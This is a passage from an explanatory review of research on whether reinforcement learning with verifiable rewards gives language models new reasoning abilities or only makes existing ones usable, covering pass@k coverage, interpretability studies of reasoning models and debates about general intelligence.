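This result is compatible with Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation caused forgetting and reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues measured losses outside maths, while Wu and colleagues measured coverage within it. A model could well learn new maths methods by imitation and also become worse at conversation.

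### Lucky guesses

A maths checker usually tests only the final answer, so a model with enough attempts can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random each time would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

When a language model can't solve a problem, more varied answers make it more likely that one will happen to be right, even though the model isn't guessing at random. This favours base models, because Wu and colleagues found that RLVR made final answers less varied in every pair of base and trained models they compared, even where it made the choice of individual words more varied.

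Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind rare successes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they checked the problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. On the 18 that were left, the two models' curves still crossed.

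One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct shows how difficult such checks are. The problem is about 900 residents who each own up to four things, and the answer is 73. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel. The formula is right, so this is more than a guess, but a strict marker would have rejected the chain of reasoning.

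*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It concludes that RLVR encourages correct reasoning and that the older measure hides this. However, the new measure depends on a reliable judge of reasoning, which is much harder to build than a program that compares two numerical answers.

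Guessing probably inflates the base models' maths scores at very large k. It is unlikely to explain the programming results, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

### What an ideal update would do

The theory of RLVR doesn't predict a loss of coverage. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, the goal for a single question is to find the distribution of answers $\pi$ that maximises

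$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{base})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{base}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

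Suppose a base model uses a common correct method with probability 0.20 and a rare correct method with probability 0.02, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.78. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Each correct method then gets a weight of $e^4$, or about 54.6. Dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.854 for the common method, 0.085 for the rare method and 0.061 for a wrong answer.

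Both correct methods have become about 4.3 times as likely, so the ratio between them is still 10 to 1. Wu and colleagues prove this for any question with right-or-wrong rewards (their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here). It follows that pass@k can't fall at the optimum for any k.

The formula also implies that a method with probability zero stays at zero, however large its reward would be. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, but if a method turns up only once in a billion answers, training will in practice never sample it and so never reward it.

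### How training loses the rare method

If the ideal update preserves rare methods, their loss must come from how real training departs from it.

In practice, many developers leave out the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in their own runs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with $\beta$ = 0 the objective no longer refers to the base model. A model that always used the common method would then score as well as one that used both methods, because both models would always be right. But adding a penalty is evidently not enough. When Yue and colleagues added one of strength 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

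Another departure is that training samples only a few answers per question. With eight samples, the common method in the example appears in 83% of groups and the rare one in 15%. When only the common method appears, the update raises its probability and may lower that of the rare method.

The rare method would fall behind even with unlimited samples. In a simplified model where each method has one adjustable score, which determines its probability, a basic policy-gradient update changes the score by

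$$\Delta_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the method's current probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. In the example $\bar r$ is 0.22, so the common method's score rises by 0.156 units and the rare method's by only 0.0156. At first both become more likely, because probability moves away from wrong answers. Once the common method has reached 0.90, with the rare one at 0.01, further updates make the rare one less likely even though it is always right.

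This matches how coverage changed when Wu and colleagues trained a small distilled model. They counted an olympiad benchmark problem as solved if the model got it right within 256 attempts. After 30 updates, the model had gained 13 problems it could not solve before training and lost 22 it could. After 300 updates, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

In a real network, all questions share the same parameters, so an update that favours a method on one problem may suppress a different method needed for another. Yue and colleagues also made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model's answers. Its pass@k rose slightly but remained below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

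### Much longer training

Nvidia researchers argued that RLVR can extend what a model can solve if it runs long enough on varied tasks, and they developed a method for this called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from the starting model grows until it dominates. ProRL periodically replaces the starting model with a more recent version as the reference for this penalty, and resets the optimiser, which tracks past updates. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which uses the same kind of reset, reports that simply continuing one run caused a sharp drop in programming scores.

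Resets let the model keep learning, but they also weaken the formula's protection of rare methods. After a reset, the penalty preserves the ratios in the latest model, so it does little to preserve a method that has nearly disappeared by then.

Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models and several others by recording which problems each model solved at least once before RLVR and which it solved at least once afterwards. Four of ProRL's developers are among the authors. In most comparisons, each model had 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per problem, but OLMo 2 had 256.

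| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to luck, since a problem that a model solves once in thousands of attempts may easily go unsolved in the next few thousand. But luck would add about as many losses as gains, so it could explain the small differences for Phi-4 and OLMo 2, but not ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains. Even so, ProRL kept 93% of the problems that its starting model could solve, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept at least 97%.

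The table shows the effect of RLVR on models that already had other post-training, so these comparisons are weak evidence about raw base models. All but one of the starting models were already reasoning models, mostly distilled from R1, and the other, OLMo 2's, had been through preference tuning.

ProRL's gains were mostly outside maths. In one set of tasks, a model has to colour a 20-point graph so that no two linked points share a colour. ProRL solved 88% of these tasks on the first attempt and all of them within eight. Its starting model solved none on the first attempt and 90% within 4,096. On boxnet, a planning task, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% solved compared with 35% for the starting model.

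The starting model often gave answers in a form that the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, while ProRL had learned the expected form from training on similar tasks. To make these comparisons fair, Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more notations. They suspect that some of ProRL's apparent new ability is greater reliability at formatting answers, or at combining steps that the starting model could already do separately.

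### Putting known skills together

Combining known steps could itself be a new skill. A model might know one function that doubles a number and another that adds three, but still fail when it has to apply one to the result of the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in a 2026 conference paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. This would count against the view that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent.

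*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to maths by chaining two problems, so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. The researchers trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs averaged 73.7% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for the same model trained on single problems. Models of 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters also improved. The result shows that practice on short chains transfers to longer ones, but not whether the original model would have solved the longer chains in a few hundred attempts, because both scores are averages for trained models.

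Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked at the structure of solutions as well as the scores. Their task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right. Pass@k doesn't show such differences because it counts any correct solution, whatever its structure.

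Other experiments found much smaller gains. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills, often to above 69% accuracy, then tested them on problems that needed two skills at once. In almost all cases the models failed to combine them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*OMEGA* trained its models on the skills only in isolation, which probably explains much of the disagreement. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although training on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

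However, even practice on combined tasks can fail. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. The training helped considerably if the models had earlier imitated solutions to two-part problems. Without those examples it didn't help at all, although the models could do each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. It probably happens because a model that never solves a whole problem never earns a reward. Zhang and colleagues' small models similarly needed some earlier exposure to a setting before they could learn from practice in it.

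### A few worked solutions at the boundary

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to provide that missing first success. With GRPO, a model learns from a question only if the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains both right and wrong answers is

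$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With 16 answers and $p$ = 0.001, the chance that at least one is correct is only 1.6%. At $p$ = 0.05 it is 56%, so a small improvement on a very hard problem makes that problem much more useful for training.

The researchers first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems the model never or almost never solved. They then picked 20 to 43 of these, had a stronger model write full solutions, and trained the original model to imitate them. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times on each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

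Averaged over three maths benchmarks and all five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. By the paper's count, the models initially failed 538 problems. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. Gains outnumbered losses, the reverse of ProRL's result.

However, the new methods may have come from the teacher's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues report no version that only imitated those solutions, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown. The effect of ordinary RLVR also differed greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. RLVR raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B and lowered it on all three for Llama 3.1 8B.

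Some of the starting scores are also implausibly low. Cai and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from a later version of R1 solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues measured 31% per attempt on the same competition for a much smaller distilled DeepSeek model. Answers may have been cut off or unreadable to the checker, in which case some of the gain comes from learning to finish in the right form. The counts of unsolved problems also need caution, because the paper's percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 at the start, but the reported count is 86.

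### Variety that instruction tuning removes

Reasoning training makes a model's output less varied, and so can tuning it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with their tuned versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random number, the tuned models chose 7 too often. In rock-paper-scissors, they became almost fully predictable in some situations, which an opponent could exploit. In creative writing, they favoured pleasantness over originality. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

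Comparing a finished reasoning model with its raw base therefore measures both losses together. Yue and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with the one its RLVR training started from. Their maths models went from the base to RLVR without instruction tuning. Their programming models started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, but any earlier loss affected both sides of the comparison, so the losses they found at large k come from RLVR in both cases.

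A model can also give less varied answers without solving fewer problems. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base did on all three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it solved 53.3%, compared with the base's 26.7%. Either a strong preference for the number 7 doesn't prevent a model from finding varied solutions to maths problems, or the model's other training made up for the loss.

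### Whether rare successes are usable

A success that comes once in 256 attempts is useful only if someone can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with proofs that a computer can check. For these tasks, pass@k measures an ability that people can use if they are willing to run k attempts.

Without a checker, the user has to choose among the answers. A common method is to take the most frequent one, but a correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts will usually lose to a more frequent wrong one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical value.

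Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. The small distilled model that ProRL started from generated about 10,400 tokens per maths answer on average, so 8,192 attempts at one problem would take around 85 million tokens. The same model's success on 20-point graphs after 4,096 attempts is of little use when another model nearly always succeeds on the first.

Where the curves cross is therefore more informative than the gap at the largest number of attempts. On a task called power_function, which requires answers in scientific notation, ProRL solved 62% of problems on the first attempt and its starting model solved 47%. The starting model overtook ProRL at 16 attempts and solved every problem within 32, while ProRL was still at 90% after 1,024. Running 32 attempts is feasible, so this is a practical loss of flexibility, but for most purposes a crossing point in the thousands would not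 be.

Rare successes also matter to developers because later reinforcement learning can build only on methods that the model still samples. A model that has lost a rare method may perform better now but have less to learn from in later training.

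## What the reasoning text and the network's internals show

Scores show how often a reasoning model succeeds where its predecessor fails, but not what training changed. Researchers have looked for that change in the model's chains of thought and in the numbers the network computes while writing them. Several who looked inside the network conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

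### Kinds of reasoning step

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, including checking a step, working backwards from the goal, reframing the problem and judging whether one knows enough to solve it. GPT-4.1 marked the passages in each chain of thought that showed each element, and scored the element as absent, partly present or present.

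The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered 171,485 reasoning chains from 17 models, along with 54 transcripts of people thinking aloud. According to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, the models used a fairly wide range of elements on well-structured tasks such as textbook maths. On open-ended cases and moral dilemmas, they mostly worked forward one step at a time, even though more variety was associated with success on those tasks.

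A later revision weakens the contrast with people. Li and colleagues collected 1,346 transcripts of people working on 30 new problems and gave the same problems to 15 of the models. On the less structured problems, people, like the models, used fewer elements. The models still differed from people in that they monitored their own reasoning less on such problems and usually began building a solution before working out what the problem involved. In both groups, successful reasoning started with identifying the relevant features and constraints.

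Starting on a solution too early could explain some of the wrong answers to altered riddles, but the study can't show whether reasoning training causes models to start early. All the text models were reasoning models, and Li and colleagues compared them only with people. An instruction-tuned model might start even sooner.

Li and colleagues also turned the successful patterns into prompts. For a dilemma, the prompt told the model to isolate the competing positions, then list possible resolutions, then trace the consequences of each. The strongest models gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 on dilemmas, while weaker models lost accuracy. The strong models could evidently follow a better approach than the one they used unprompted. But Li and colleagues define dilemmas as having no clearly satisfactory solution, so accuracy on them depends heavily on the grader's judgement.

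### Arguments within a chain of thought

Researchers from Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the models' reasoning on more than 8,000 problems, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*. Gemini's labels agreed substantially with those of human raters.

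DeepSeek-R1's outputs contained self-posed questions with answers, and shifts in perspective, more often than DeepSeek-V3's. QwQ-32B's outputs contained far more open conflicts between viewpoints than those of Qwen2.5-32B, its instruction-tuned counterpart. On one chemistry problem, R1 detected partway through that it was using the wrong molecule. V3's output on the same problem contained no self-questioning, and its answer was wrong.

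This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because R1 could change its approach more often than V3 and still do so less often than a person. As is usual with sibling models, the comparison is limited because R1 and V3 also differ in their other post-training.

The researchers then tested whether the conversational style affects accuracy. In a small model distilled from R1, they found an internal feature that was active on expressions of surprise or realisation. Boosting it raised accuracy on a maths task from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its intermediate results more often. In separate training runs, base models rewarded for accuracy began to write more conversationally without being shown any examples of dialogue.

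Counting a model's shifts of perspective doesn't measure its flexibility, because a shift only helps if the new perspective is better. The model that changed "permanently infertile" rabbits to "temporarily" infertile ones also shifted its perspective, but from the right reading to a wrong one.

### Steering the base model

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network trained to break down a model's activations (the lists of numbers the model computes at each token) into combinations of a few patterns from a fixed set. Researchers call these patterns features and work out what each one represents by reading the text on which it is active.

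In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find kinds of reasoning step without choosing them in advance. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and allowed only 5 to 50 features, so that each feature had to cover a broad kind of sentence. A language model then named what sentences grouped under each feature had in common. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder five times from different random starting points, 93% of its features matched across runs on average.

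For each kind of step, they then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model write that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model wrote solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. When both models predicted the same next token, the program added no vector. When they differed, the autoencoder identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, and the program added the matching vector, but the base model still generated the text.

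Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

These are the results, in per cent, for three reasoning models that share the base Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
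| R1-Distill-32B | imitation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | both | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Recovery averaged 76% across four pairs trained by reinforcement learning, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the four imitation pairs, although their published scores average 8.5% over all three tests. They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones.

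The controls support the method. When the program picked the kind of step at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When random vectors replaced the trained ones, the base model performed worse than it did without steering.

But the 76% is an average, and recovery differed greatly by model size. On the two harder tests, it was 83% to 107% for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, and only 49% to 60% for the two largest. Around half of the larger models' improvement on harder maths is therefore still unexplained.

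Some of the recovered improvement may not come from better reasoning. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter base scored 69.5% on GSM8K, while a 1.5-billion-parameter base specialised for maths scored 74.0%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so part of the gap probably comes from its not answering the question properly, which is the confound Chan and colleagues described.

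The low recovery for imitation is also ambiguous because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their method may have failed to find the right vectors. In that case, the base model could be capable of more of these steps than the results suggest.

### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained with GRPO on 120 problems from the AIME competition. They also had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

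They also tried simpler changes to the base model's text:

| What the base model wrote | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Its own text throughout | 10.0% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own most likely token where the models differed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token where the models differed | 18.4% |
| (The trained model alone) | 19.3% |

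Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain from training. That estimate is rough, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

The trained model writes "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Inserting the word by rule more than halved the base model's score, so the word alone does not seem to produce the gain. Zhang and colleagues also examined successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings or reflective words. "Wait" seems to help only where there is something to check. In one answer, the program inserted it just after the base model had added two numbers, and the model went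 on to check for double-counting.

The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer, more than the paper's subtitle suggests with "a few decisions". That is enough to pass on parts of a solution as well as the timing of each step. Venhoff and colleagues' 5 to 15 steering vectors can carry far less information, so their recovery is better evidence that the base model already had the skills. Zhang and colleagues' 90.5% shows where differences between the models' choices matter, but not that the base model could have made those choices itself.

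The mixed answers also retained more variety. Within 256 attempts, they solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Better accuracy may therefore not require the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't show that training created reasoning unavailable to the base model.

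### Format before arithmetic

Autoencoders trained separately at different stages of training learn different sets of features, which makes it hard to follow a feature over time. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues solved this by training a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

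The analysis mainly covered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 updates of GRPO. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the layers near the output. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the borders of formulas, while those that weakened were active on the objects and units mentioned in a problem.

Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under strict marking, which requires the answer to be in a prescribed format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% under lenient marking, which accepts a correct answer in any format. Most of the gain under strict marking therefore came from putting answers in the prescribed format.

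Steering the starting model by adding the strengthened features to its activations gave 19.2% under strict marking and 33.3% under lenient marking. The abstract says this recovers "around 80%" of the gain, but by these figures the steered model did slightly better than the trained one.

Better formatting can also be mistaken for transfer. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points on MATH500 under strict marking but only 3 under lenient marking. Longer training did improve the model's mathematics, with lenient accuracy rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more updates.

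Du and colleagues then asked whether training had enabled the model to solve any problems that the base model could not. Using a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The base was right in 23.5% of single samples, so these problems were already well within its reach. Even with no failures among 29 problems, the share of such problems beyond the base could be as high as

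$$1 - 0.05^{1/29} \approx 10\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Harder problems would also be a better test of new abilities than grade-school ones. In another of their experiments, putting solved examples in the prompt raised a base model from 39.6% to 74.8% on GSM8K, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, the examples raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%.

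Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features made almost no difference. The arithmetic features stayed active throughout the answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. Activating them in the base model added only about 6 points, compared with 34 from training. If the base model had the complete skill and lacked only a signal to use it, activating them should have helped more. However, holding features at a fixed level is a crude substitute for a pattern that changes from token to token.

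There may also be changes that this method can't detect. The autoencoder left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same start

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, a paper from April, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths data, one copy of each by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. They compared the copies with a crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder that describes several models with one shared set of features. To measure how far a feature belongs to the trained model, they used the size of the vector that represents it in each model:

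$$\frac{\|d_{\text{trained}}\|}{\|d_{\text{trained}}\| + \|d_{\text{base}}\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means the feature is almost exclusive to the trained model. Imitation produced many features above 0.8 and nearly eliminated some that the base model had used. Reinforcement learning produced few extreme values in either direction.

This fits both the forgetting that Huan and colleagues measured after imitation and the new test scores. Imitation cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning left it at 76.1%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, reinforcement learning raised the score from 20.1% to 50.5%. The questions have five options, so Qwen3-4B-Base started at about the score guessing would give, and some of its gain may come from learning to answer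 in the right format.

Shi and colleagues claim to have found the features that make reinforcement learning generalise, 50 in one model and 16 in the other. They selected non-maths questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong. Switching the features off made the trained model get 14% to 46% of these questions wrong, depending on the test, and boosting them in the base model let it solve 12.5% to 56%.

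The choice of questions makes both results hard to interpret. The base model had got every question wrong and the trained model had got every one right, so the base model's score could only rise and the trained model's could only fall. If boosting the features made the base model switch to another option at random, it would be right a third of the time on a four-option question and a quarter of the time on a five-option one. Seven of the ten reported gains are below that level or within five points of it. The features probably affect the answers, but testing their role in generalisation requires a comparison with equally strong changes to random features.

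Shi and colleagues also report that the features most specific to reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training, but Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 updates. The disagreement may come partly from Shi and colleagues' method. They trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that features from separate crosscoders aren't directly comparable.

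### How much existing skills explain

The strongest evidence that training mostly changes when a model uses its existing skills comes from short reinforcement learning runs on small models, tested on fairly easy maths. The evidence is weaker on harder maths, where steering recovers only about half of the larger models' gains, and solved examples in the prompt recover about a third of the gain on MATH500.

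The explanation also doesn't describe imitation well. QwQ-32B, which learned through both imitation and reinforcement learning, looked much more like the distilled models than like those trained only by reinforcement learning. R1 also learned through both, so the explanation may cover only part of what changed in R1.

"Existing skill" is also a loose term. Someone who knows every legal chess move still has to learn when to play each one, and most people would call that learning chess. If a hard problem takes dozens of well-timed steps, a model that can produce each step but can't order them doesn't yet have the skill to solve it.

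### Why better timing can make a model more or less flexible

Suppose a model can either apply a practised formula, which always solves familiar problems but never altered ones, or work from the stated conditions, which solves 60% of both kinds. If it uses each method half the time, it solves 80% of familiar problems and 30% of altered ones.

Training only on familiar problems might raise the model's use of the formula to 95%. It would then solve 98% of familiar problems and 3% of altered ones. Training on both kinds might instead teach it to pick the better method 95% of the time, and it would then solve 98% of familiar problems and 57% of altered ones. The only thing training would change in either case is when the model uses each method, but the first model would become less flexible and the second more flexible.

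Whether training makes a model more or less flexible therefore depends on which situations the training rewards. In Pang and Wang's experiment, a mix of practice tasks made a model use the more general method almost twice as often on harder problems. If a rigid model still has the other method, a prompt may also be enough to make the model use it again. One sentence in the prompt did this for Qwen3-32B on Jang and colleagues' altered maths problems.

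### What the chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model reads its earlier words when choosing the next one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, borrowing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the length of the base model's answers. But the chain is not a record of how the network chose each word, and rewarding correct answers doesn't require it to be one.

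A model can therefore write text that looks like careful reasoning even when its computation has failed. When Du and colleagues removed the arithmetic features, the model kept writing solutions that looked structured but had wrong numbers. Li and colleagues found that models' wrong answers remained highly coherent, while people's became incoherent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, all 282 answers with six or more inserted "Wait"s were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly that often.

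The same limit applies when GPT-4.1 or Gemini labels a passage as checking or as a change of perspective, because the label describes the wording. To find out whether a check has any effect, researchers have to alter the text or the activations and see whether the answer changes. In the riddle about the rabbits, the chain of thought shows where the model abandoned the right reading, but not what in the network made that likely or whether reasoning training made it more likely.

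## What the findings imply for claims of general intelligence

People on both sides of the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) cite results like these, but they often mean different things by the term. OpenAI uses it for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* (2026) from the Romanian news site HotNews. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

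A system could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting ARC Prize's. If a company trained a model on each common job separately, the model might do most paid work but still learn new skills slowly. Flexibility would help a system meet OpenAI's definition, but ARC Prize's definition is almost entirely about flexibility.

People who expect reasoning training to lead towards AGI also disagree about how. Some say that the training itself creates general ability, others that it makes abilities from pretraining usable, and others that it will generalise once the training tasks are varied enough. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the other two.

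### Reasoning training as a source of general ability

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who commented on Yue and colleagues' results, had argued in early 2025 that reasoning models would improve well beyond maths and code. In his Interconnects essay *Why reasoning models will generalize*, he explains that a language model stores its knowledge in its weights and produces one token at a time. A chain of thought lets it split a problem into small pieces, keep intermediate results in the text and spend more computation on the parts that need it. If reasoning training teaches a model to put more effort into harder problems, he argues, that skill should help in almost any subject.

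Lambert also quotes a passage from *DeepSeek-R1*, according to which behaviours such as reflection and trying other approaches "arise spontaneously" during reinforcement learning.

He expected reasoning models to become superhuman at tasks with checkable answers, to beat ordinary models in many areas without such answers, and to be better but more expensive at the rest. He did not predict a system that would be best at everything. He thought there would be ample evidence by the end of 2025, and some of it supports him. Reasoning models did better on ARC grids and on medical questions with the right answer removed, and training one base model on maths with reinforcement learning improved its scores on conversation and following instructions.

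Lambert's evidence at the time was weaker. He noted that R1 topped a leaderboard for creative writing and humour, but DeepSeek had also trained R1 on general material and human preferences. He acknowledged that reasoning models were benefiting from other advances in post-training.

His argument also doesn't account for subjects that depend on knowledge. Putting more effort into a legal question doesn't give a model a rule it never learned. Hu and colleagues found that training on maths and code left average scores on law, medicine and finance almost unchanged.

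That result counts against the claim that the training creates general ability, but most of the models were small. A stronger test would train a large model only on maths, exclude gains from better formatting, and then test it on subjects that share few methods with maths. If the model kept improving at maths but not at the other subjects, the training would be producing a skill specific to maths.

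### Reasoning training as a way to use what pretraining taught

In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that combining reasoning with "a much bigger model" could produce the first "signs of life on genuine new scientific knowledge". The Decoder took this to mean he knew the limits of reinforcement learning. That goes further than the quotation, in which Altman describes what the combination might achieve, not what reinforcement learning can't do alone.

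OpenAI also credits the combination in later statements. On its September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, it says the model brings together big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model's training run was also the company's largest so far. This shows what OpenAI invested in, but not how much each part contributed.

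A simple model shows why both parts would have to grow. Suppose that a base model has the skills needed for a share $b$ of tasks, and that it uses them correctly on a share $u$ of those tasks. Its success rate is then

$$s = b \times u$$

With $b$ = 0.6 and $u$ = 0.5, the model succeeds 30% of the time. Perfect reasoning training would raise $u$ to 1 and the success rate to 60%. A higher success rate would require a base model with more skills.

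Much of the evidence from repeated sampling and from inside the network fits the view that reasoning training makes hidden skills usable. If that view is right, GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning training, may have had skills that its users never saw. That would weaken the conclusion, which some drew after the model disappointed many people in 2025, that scaling had stopped helping.

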